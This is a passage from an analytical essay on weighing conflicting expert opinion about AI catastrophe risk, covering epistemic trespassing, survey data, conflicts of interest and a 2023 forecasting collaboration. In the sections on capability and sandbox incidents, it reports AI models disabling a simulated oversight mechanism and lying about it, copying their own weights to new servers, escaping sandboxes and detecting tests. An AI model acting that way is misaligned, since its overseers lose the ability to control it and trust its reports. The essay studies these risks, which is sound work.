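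Experts can easily trespass on other fields by accident when they answer what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which draw on several fields. The question of what killed the dinosaurs, for example, involves geologists and climate scientists as well as palaeontologists. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe is at least as mixed. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Hinton told the BBC in September that AI systems could launch devastating cyberattacks and design very nasty viruses. His scientific reputation rests on neural networks, but the danger from a designed virus also depends on laboratory work, immunity and public health. LeCun also leaves his field when he compares the safety of AI with that of jet aircraft.

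Ballantyne considers three defences an expert might offer for judging questions in another field: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that evidence from their own field already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He expects the third to be among the most common and doubts that it often works. In one experiment he describes, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth. Their knowledge carried over because the new task had the same structure. In another study, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters answered with a number because they treated the question as an ordinary sum.

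Critics object to the idea of trespassing itself. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is hard to settle for AI risk because alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend, would count LeCun as an outsider, while machine-learning professors would exclude many alignment researchers. Crossing a boundary can also be responsible. A doctor in charge of a frail patient may rightly reject a surgeon's advice to operate, without being a better surgeon, because the doctor knows more about the patient's chances of recovery.

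Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a middle position. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but almost always lack the sense, gained through long experience in a field, of whom to defer to and when to be cautious about dissenting.

Ballantyne suspects that answering most important questions requires trespassing, and he advises people never to do it alone. He does not count conditional claims of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows" as trespassing. Officials can put questions to famous witnesses in the same conditional form. Hinton has no special authority on whether AI could help a novice make a dangerous virus. But a committee could ask him whether, if biologists found that it could, developers would be able to train that ability out of a model and be confident it was gone.

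### The skills behind one prediction

A typical story in which AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe combines at least six claims, each of which calls for different knowledge.

| Part of the story | Skill needed to judge it |
|---|---|
| AI becomes better than people at planning, research and persuasion | Machine learning |
| Training gives it aims that its makers did not intend, and their tests miss this | Alignment research |
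| It gets past the barriers meant to hold it | Computer security |
| It can then kill or disempower a very large number of people | Biology and public health, if it uses a pathogen |
| Companies build and deploy such systems despite the danger | Economics |
| Governments fail to prevent or contain the disaster | Politics and international relations |
| All of this happens by a given date | Forecasting, to combine the other judgements |

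Suppose two machine-learning researchers both give the first part an 80% chance. One guesses 80% for each of the next five, assuming the earlier parts have happened, and the other guesses 50%. Multiplying the six numbers gives 26% for the first researcher and 2.5% for the second. Their final estimates differ tenfold, even though they agree about the only part on which either is an expert. The example shows how a distinguished scientist's forecast can depend mostly on opinions about subjects outside that scientist's expertise. The products are not real estimates of the risk, since a catastrophe could come about in other ways, such as deliberate misuse.

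Specialists may also reach different conclusions from the same event because each understands a different part of it. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. These experts are well placed to explain how an agent got out of a sandbox, but judging whether its successors will be clever enough to escape a well-built sandbox also requires knowledge of machine learning.

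Nobody has shown expertise in the whole of AI risk. In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has unusually many true beliefs about a field's main questions. Hinton and LeCun can't both be largely right about extinction, and nobody can yet establish which of them fails this test. In Goldman's weaker sense, an expert need only know the existing evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. Some people probably meet that standard for AI risk, including some who have won no prizes. But good general judgement may not help them much in estimating the probability of extinction. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'.

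*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning of extinction, attributes the lack of consensus to the field's immaturity and mostly recommends comparing the arguments. This explanation is plausible, but in an immature field the alarmed experts have shaky methods too, not only the sceptics.

A Turing Award or a Nobel Prize shows that someone made discoveries their peers consider outstanding. It is good evidence that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun understand neural networks, and it rules out some lazy arguments. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, notes that critics of the alignment community used to point out that few modern machine-learning experts endorsed it. Hinton and Bengio made that criticism much harder to sustain by voicing concern about AI risk. LeCun's dissent makes it equally hard to claim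 that anyone who understands the technology must be afraid of it. Beyond that, the prizes help little with the lower rows of the table.

### What the least worried researchers know

If much of the dispute concerns alignment, it matters whether sceptical researchers have studied it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements.

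Field found two clusters of belief. In the first, which he calls the "controllable tool" view, people who thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. The second, the "uncontrollable agent" view, is that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

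The clusters overlap more than you would expect from their names. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field inferred the clusters from correlations between answers, but the same correlations could appear if opinion varied smoothly from one extreme to the other, with most people somewhere in the middle.

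The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Among those who knew at least fairly well what scalable oversight is (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation, were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in their answers. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, which overstates it.

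The paper is inconsistent about how many people knew the term "instrumental convergence". According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the main text 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A table classes 63% as unfamiliar with the term, including people who had heard of it but knew nothing more. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so well over 21% had heard of it. Quoting the abstract therefore makes researchers seem less familiar with the term than they reported being.

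Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten of the 111 respondents, but the true number was probably smaller. No whole number of people is 9.3% of 111, but all four occupation percentages Field reports fit a total of 86 people, eight of them in safety. The safety researchers' average ratings of the nine statements all fit a group of seven. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey.

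Even a group this small could affect the comparison. The safety researchers' average response to "we can always turn off AIs" was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, so if there were seven of them, none can have agreed. About 20 of the respondents who finished the survey would have known scalable oversight well. If all seven safety researchers were among those 20, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 23%, still well below 41%.

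Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a machine-learning researcher's essay in *New Scientist*, offers some support. The researcher once assumed colleagues had good reasons not to worry about extinction, but concluded after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical. In this account, after several waves of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded.

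The causation could also run the other way. Someone who fears AI has more reason to read about instrumental convergence, and perhaps to make a career of safety research, than someone who finds the idea silly. Nor does knowing a field's vocabulary show that its claims are true. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but he still dismisses astrology. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to conclude that ignorance of engineering causes alarm.

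In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts: three warnings about technology, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show a significant effect. If sceptics were unconcerned only because they hadn't heard the arguments, the warnings should probably have changed their views more. But the reading took under five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per text. A better experiment would randomly assign some researchers to a full course on AI safety, so that prior concern didn't determine who learned the material, and compare their later views with those of researchers who hadn't taken it.

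Until someone runs that experiment, officials can test witnesses' knowledge directly by asking a sceptic to explain instrumental convergence and say where it goes wrong, and asking an alarmed witness to explain how companies train current models. A witness who can't deserves little extra weight on that part of the argument.

### Interests on every side

People can also know an argument and avoid taking it seriously. Bengio admitted in October to motivated reasoning, which came from attachment to his life's work. A register of shareholdings would not reveal that attachment.

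Financial interests are easier to study. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

An expert's interests are a reason to give a statement less weight when they would lead the expert to make it whether or not it was true. Suppose a chief executive would call a product safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 80% of the time if it was dangerous. A listener who starts with a 10% suspicion of danger should lower it only to about 8.6% after this reassurance. If the same executive would warn of danger 20% of the time when the product was dangerous and 5% of the time when it was safe, a warning should raise the listener's suspicion from 10% to about 31%. This invented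 example shows why a statement against interest deserves extra weight. If the executive also stood to gain from issuing warnings, they would warn about a safe product more than 5% of the time, and a warning would be weaker evidence of danger.

Huang is the simplest case. Nvidia would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown, so he has a reason to dismiss the danger whether or not it exists. His opinion is therefore weak evidence, though it may still be correct.

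The executives who issue warnings are harder to assess. Wallstreetcn reports that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called in September for slower development and regulatory review. A slowdown could cost them revenue, but strict rules could burden smaller rivals more, and warning that a product might end the world also promotes it as powerful. Aidan Gomez, who runs one of the smaller companies, Cohere, said that big firms pursuing human-level AI should not be the only ones shaping the rules, a position that would benefit him if governments adopted it.

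Many employees own shares in the companies they criticise. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him and asks whether he and his colleagues will do so when the company's planned stock-market flotation brings in billions. The question is fair, because the promise costs him nothing until he has to keep it. But shares also give employees a reason to keep quiet about danger, so their warnings go against their financial interest unless they expect fear to raise the share price. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity, because he gave up his job, but it doesn't show that his estimate is accurate.

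LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to large language models, so he gains if investors believe those models have reached their limits. He already dismissed the risk when he worked for Meta, so his new company can't have caused his opinion, though Meta also had reasons to welcome it. Fortune (2023) noted that Bengio was the only one of the three prizewinners who had not taken a job with a tech giant. He has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build a safer kind of AI and will find it easier to raise money if people fear the usual kind.

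Organisations that receive money to reduce AI risk would lose much of their purpose if the risk turned out to be negligible. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding, and that outsiders will struggle to notice. Field's survey, which he carried out during the fellowship that funded it, reported that doubters of AI safety tend to know less about the subject. His funding is a reason to check his figures, as one should check a drug company's, but not to discard them.

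In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a novice should do when all the experts may have biases or interests. One partial answer is to rely less on experts' word and more on what others can check. For example, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. The company had a commercial reason not to disclose them, so it is more credible that they happened. If it also gives independent investigators its records, they can judge how serious the incidents were without trusting OpenAI.

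### What people inside the companies can see

Employees of AI companies have the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they also see things outsiders can't. According to Wallstreetcn, Bengio responded to Coxon's resignation on 9 September by saying that scientists in these companies usually notice risks months before a model's public release, and that society needs to hear from them. If he is right, a professor who has used only the public models may be judging technology that is months out of date.

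However, employees' private knowledge mostly concerns the upper rows of the table, such as what the newest models can do and whether barriers contain them. It gives employees no special insight into how governments will respond.

Even on technical questions, an insider's fear may rest on a public argument. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He told CNN that he is scared by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what the models can do now. Christiano has made a similar argument publicly, and outsiders can assess it as well as Coxon can. Coxon's experience adds most where he can report something he saw, such as how much of a company's research its models already do.

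Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that key staff still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Finding such a plan is close to his own job, so the admission goes against his professional interest. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, wrote that such fears were common among her peers there and at Google DeepMind, where she used to work.

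These statements don't show how common the fears are. Zeteo chose its nine people because they had warned of the danger, so they were certain to agree. Selection also affects who works at the companies. Some people who take extinction seriously may join Anthropic to work on preventing it, which would make its staff more worried than researchers elsewhere. Others with the same fear may refuse to work there, which would have the opposite effect. Which effect is larger probably varies between companies, and between safety teams and other staff.

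Colleagues also influence one another. If fifty employees each study a model's behaviour and separately become alarmed, their agreement is much stronger evidence than if one respected colleague had alarmed the other forty-nine. An outsider who hears only the fifty opinions can't distinguish the two cases. Reassurance may spread in the same way through a team whose members all want to release the product they have spent a year building.

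Bengio's October appeal for safety-minded staff to leave the companies could make these problems worse. If many follow his advice, opinion inside the companies will become more reassuring even if the models are no safer. Those who leave will be free to speak but will not see the next model. Regulators would learn more by questioning the same employees anonymously before and after they work with a new system. If previously relaxed employees became more worried, it would be hard to attribute the change to who chose to join the company, although their colleagues might have influenced them. Regulators could also ask what each person had observed and send outside specialists to examine the system.

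## What the experts disagree about

Two witnesses before a committee could know the same research and have no financial interests to declare, yet one could call an AI catastrophe likely and the other call it absurd. More evidence will help only if they disagree about the evidence. They may instead mean different things by "catastrophe", accept different kinds of proof, or want different futures.

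### Kinds of disagreement

Disputes over a definition end once people use the word in the same way. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out or collapsed for at least a million years. Billions of people ruled by machines would not qualify, though they might well have counted as "disempowered" in the AI Impacts survey. One participant's estimate of catastrophe fell because they moved some of the probability to an AI takeover, so the lower estimate does not mean they were optimistic.

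A dispute about fact concerns something that has already happened or is true now, so records or tests could settle it. For example, LeCun claims that the agents in this summer's incidents did as they were asked, while Bengio claims that they acted against instructions. The logs should make it possible to tell who is right, but both may be. An agent that passes a test by breaking out of its sandbox has done what its operators asked, but in a way they had forbidden.

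Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives. In Rosenberg's study, the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

People can also agree on every observation and still differ over how much proof they need. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried group applied it to the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside machines cleverer than themselves. Huang's complaint that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science" is also mostly about the standard of proof, although it sounds like a correction of fact.

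Experts would still differ in their values even if they all agreed on the probabilities. Some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad for AI to displace humans as the dominant force. Sharply different forecasts can also lead to the same policy. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

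### Capability, propensity and deployment

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), traces disagreement about loss of control to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. Bengio chaired the report and is a party to the dispute, but its senior advisers included Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey, and Hinton.

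The relevant capabilities include deceiving people, evading monitoring, planning over long periods and self-replicating. When researchers in one experiment told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control, but noted that the length of task systems could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That judgement is already becoming outdated, as the independent evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November.

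Propensity is separate from capability, since a system may be able to deceive its operators and never do it. Training can produce bad tendencies by accident. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to reach a place rather than to collect coins. Deployment covers how important the systems around an AI are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

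LeCun disputes all three parts. On capability, Park reports LeCun saying in Seoul that today's AI does not understand the physical world well enough, so progress will require a new kind of system. On propensity, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. His complaint about leaky sandboxes concerns deployment. Christiano's claim about a feedback loop concerns capability, and his worry about training for reward concerns propensity. Most of Bengio's evidence to the Security Council also concerned propensity.

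Loss of control needs all three conditions, so LeCun has to be right only that one of them is absent, provided it stays absent. This gives him an advantage, but a smaller one than it appears, because the conditions are linked. Companies have more reason to give wide permissions to a capable agent than to a clumsy one. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback that trains them. If a government relies on capability staying low and capability then rises, the other two protections may weaken at the same time.

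### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The fullest attempt to find out what divides the two sides is now more than three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release, and published the results in 2024. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why.

The Institute recruited 22 people, eleven sceptical of AI risk and eleven worried about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them, and the organisers expected each to put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 above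 10%. The organisers picked the two groups because their views were far apart, so neither was a representative sample.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading a set of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Both groups then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a one-hour video call with somebody from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change somebody's view of the main question. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants answered most of these in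 about ten minutes each and considered four for about an hour each.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, while a sixth increase only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so it is unclear whether they moved towards the other side as a group.

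Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap.

**Poor engagement between the two sides may not explain their disagreement.** After the 2022 tournament, critics suggested that the superforecasters had never encountered the best arguments for AI risk. In a survey at the end of the new study, each group's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other group's own list. The study's summary calls this "moderate evidence" against the critics' explanation, but its conclusion calls it "strong evidence". Moderate seems right, since the study had only 22 people and some of them still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A person can also repeat an argument accurately without appreciating how strong it is.

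The experts' different expectations for the years to 2030 accounted for little of the gap between them. No single question about that period explained more than about 5% to 10% of it.

**They expected different things in the long run.** This explanation did better. Both groups thought it very likely (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group) that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They even gave similar odds, 30% and 40% respectively, that within a thousand years AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The worried group put most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. The agreement is real, but the figures are too rough for it to count for much. The sceptics' medians for the separate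 periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%. Medians don't have to add up, but the gap shows how imprecise the estimates are.

**They had different worldviews.** The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly. The worried group thought the past was a poor guide to something as new as AI. This difference may well be the deepest source of the disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from what participants wrote and said rather than measuring it, and they don't know what causes it.

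### Why the arguments changed so few minds

By the end, most of the arguments were familiar to the participants. The calls also offered arguments rather than observations, so nobody learned from them whether a superintelligence would seek power. Participants heard intelligent people on the other side disagree with them, but they already knew about that disagreement when they signed up.

The worried and sceptical participants also had little reason to defer to each other. The organisers asked how their estimates of the probability of catastrophe would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, said by 2030 that they had halved theirs. The median estimate among the worried participants would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates. One explained that these researchers did not convince him now, so he was not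 sure why a change in their views should.

The two sides also estimated the risk in opposite ways. Sceptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, whereas worried participants listed everything that must go right for humanity to survive and multiplied those. If each list has five items and everyone gives every item a 50% chance, the sceptics put the chance of extinction at 3% and the worried participants put it at 97%. They could spend weeks refining the items without finding their real disagreement, which is over what happens if nobody does anything in particular.

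Mathematics also limits how much a consistent sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot also believe there is more than a 10% chance of new evidence raising it to 1%, because that possibility alone would put the risk above 0.1%. So small average shifts among the sceptics do not prove that they are stubborn.

A median can also stay the same when the estimates behind it change. The lowest estimate among the sceptics rose from one in a billion to one in a million, a thousandfold increase that did not affect the median.

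### The questions that might narrow the gap

The study ranked cruxes by how much participants expected the answers to change their views, allowing for how likely each answer was. An alarming event that almost nobody expects therefore ranks low, even if it would change their views a great deal. The sceptics' highest-ranked questions were about lethal technologies, AI interfering in elections and whether other superforecasters became worried. Questions about alignment research and war between major powers mattered more to the other group. The median participant on each side expected no change in their views from faster American economic growth or compulsory testing of models, though people often argue about both.

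The question that most narrowed the gap between the groups was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, while the median worried participant gave it a 25% chance. The median sceptic said the finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

The organisers illustrated its effect with two participants, whom they called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap would grow from about 23 percentage points to 30. If evaluators did not find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would shrink to about 19. Their combined probability for the finding was 22%, which makes the expected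 gap about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 points, about one point less than before. The best crux in the study therefore narrows this pair's disagreement mainly by lowering Yael's estimate if evaluators don't find the abilities.

These conditional answers can change substantially when participants spend longer on the question. When participants spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if those disasters occurred was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, perhaps because some now expected an early disaster to frighten governments into acting.

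At least one of the events in the study's questions appears to have happened already. One question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of a set of famous mathematical problems. The set includes the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026. The sceptics had put the probability at 20% and the worried group at 10%. Neither group expected it to matter much, and the worried group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was slightly lower if it happened. Yet Christiano cited mathematical results this autumn among his reasons for greater concern. He is one person, and he was responding to hundreds of results, but his reaction is a reason not to assume that people know in advance what will change their minds.

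### Whether evaluators have found the dangerous abilities

The shutdown crux is more demanding than its short description. By 31 December 2030, METR or a project with similar aims must conclude that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and evade being deactivated "in the wild". The models must show this in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them. Rosenberg and colleagues sometimes shorten the deadline to "before 2030".

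In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, however, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers. The UK AI Security Institute had found that older models were good at several tasks involved in obtaining computing power but much less consistent at others.

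The summer's incidents went further in some respects. They took place on real companies' systems, and breaking into servers is at least close to acquiring resources. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, as publicly reported, describe break-ins, not models that spread copies of themselves and then held off attempts to shut them down. On the public record, the crux has not been met. It could be met without another incident, because it depends on what evaluators conclude about models' abilities. Something equally worrying could also happen without meeting it, such as a model hiding what it is doing from its operators without ever copying itself.

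LeCun regards the incidents as "totally preventable", and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the Hugging Face break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management. Forlini also reports that LeCun thinks many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made the same criticism that week, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun and the researcher disagree about whether the companies will fix the problem in time.

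Anthropic's account supports part of each side's case. In September it reported that its models had been told they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. That fits LeCun's diagnosis. But Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it examined. A better sandbox would probably have prevented the damage but not the recklessness.

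The 2023 participants had foreseen this kind of argument. One sceptic said evaluators might find the three abilities only in a very weak form, and that this would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some worried participants said they would be reassured if tests were good enough to reveal such abilities by 2030. A crux can settle a dispute only if both sides say beforehand what each answer would mean, and governments that want to tie policy to a crux will need to be as precise.

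### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Statisticians have a formula for the difference between experts who are unsure and experts who disagree. Let *X* be the quantity that a group is forecasting, such as economic growth in 2050, and pick one expert at random. Then

Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | expert)] + Var(E[*X* | expert]).

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and E is the average. The total uncertainty on the left equals the average uncertainty within the experts' individual forecasts plus the spread between their central forecasts.

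Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 6%, and each gives a standard deviation (a typical error) of one percentage point. The average variance within experts is 1 and the variance between them is 4, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total variance. If both expected 4% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, the total variance would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement.

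The formula is less helpful for rare events. For a yes-or-no question, an expert's probability of *p* implies a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If one person gives 0.12% and another gives 20%, the medians at the end of the 2023 study, only about 11% of the total variance comes from disagreement, even though one estimate is more than 160 times the other. Most of the total comes from the second person's own uncertainty. Officials who saw only the 11% would think the two people nearly agreed. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithmic measures partly because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%.

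In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a variance decomposition to study the sources of disagreement among experts. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave the probability of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. The scenarios resembled those put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and counted an ability only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

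This design separates disagreement about how far AI will advance from disagreement about how those advances would affect the economy. As an example of the first, suppose everyone expects growth of 2% without rapid progress and 4% with it. An economist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance will forecast 2.2% overall, and one who gives it 60% will forecast 3.2%. As an example of the second, suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 35% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 2.5% growth with it and the other 9%. Their overall forecasts will be about 2.2% and 4.5%.

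Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was mainly of this last kind. Economists on average gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4% chance, yet most expected growth to stay fairly close to its historical trend. Their overall forecasts were close together, but spread out when the survey asked them to assume rapid progress. Differences between professional groups were small compared with differences within them, so a minister who replaced an economist on an advisory panel with an AI company employee would learn less than they might expect.

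If that is right, impressive new models will not by themselves settle the economic argument. But the result concerns growth and jobs, and can't simply be applied to extinction. The 2023 collaboration gives some support for applying it there, since both groups expected very capable AI this century and differed over the consequences. Still, the pace of progress is clearly part of the disagreement about catastrophe. LeCun disputes how soon very capable AI will arrive, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's estimates of catastrophe were about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress.

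### Whether the split is itself a warning

Some people find the disagreement reassuring because they think a real danger would have convinced the experts by now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone, find it alarming. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine works, and that AI is closer to alchemy than to such a field.

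A technology is usually safer while it is immature. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, because building one requires understanding how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is different because companies "grow" their systems by training them and can make them more powerful without understanding them. They ask readers to imagine physicists growing bombs the same way, setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about the principles.

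This argument is a good answer to anyone who treats disagreement as a sign of safety. It is much weaker as evidence of disaster, and its proponents concede that the split does not establish their thesis. They also draw a comparison with the Manhattan Project, where they say practically every scientist would have agreed that nuclear war could be catastrophic. The comparison is unfair because those scientists were building a weapon meant to destroy cities, while the AI dispute is over whether systems will do something that nobody intends. Experts might well disagree about that even in an older field, as economists do about the effects of rapid AI progress.

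How much the split among experts should change anyone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely such a split is if AI is dangerous than if it is not. Suppose the chance of experts being this divided is 90% if AI is heading for catastrophe and 70% if it is not. Someone who initially put the risk of catastrophe at 10% should then raise that estimate only to 12.5%. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would justify a large change.

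A sceptic can reply that if nobody understands these systems, nobody can justifiably claim to know that they will kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods, and that most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within about two years. This counts against near-certainty of doom, but it counts at least as heavily against the sceptic whose initial estimate was one in a billion, a level of confidence that engineers would struggle to justify even for machines they understand thoroughly.

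Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that one can predict an outcome without understanding the details if almost every path leads to it. Experts have long disagreed about whether almost every path does lead there by default, and the immaturity of the field doesn't settle that dispute.

The field's immaturity weakens promises of safety more. LeCun's comparison with jet aircraft depends on AI having proper safety standards. Aircraft engineers can set such standards because they largely agree on what makes an aircraft fail and how to test for it. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still find it hard to say when a model becomes dangerous enough to require safeguards. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous model could pass the tests.

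## How to combine conflicting expert probabilities

At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the median worried participant at 20%. If a minister wants a single figure, an official could offer 10.1% or 1.7% and defend either with standard statistics, because the two come from different rules for combining probabilities. Risk analysts have long needed such rules. *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) explains that experts' judgements are especially useful where "hard data" are scarce.

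### Three rules and one example

The *median* is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two if the number of answers is even. Its main advantage is that a few extreme answers hardly affect it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) describes a less obvious advantage. Near the ends of the probability scale, there is more room for error on one side than the other, so random errors pull an average towards 50% but don't move the median. The median's main disadvantage is that it ignores how far the other answers are from it. With only two experts, the median is the midpoint between their answers, here 10.1%.

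The *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average. If expert *i* gives probability *pᵢ* and has weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

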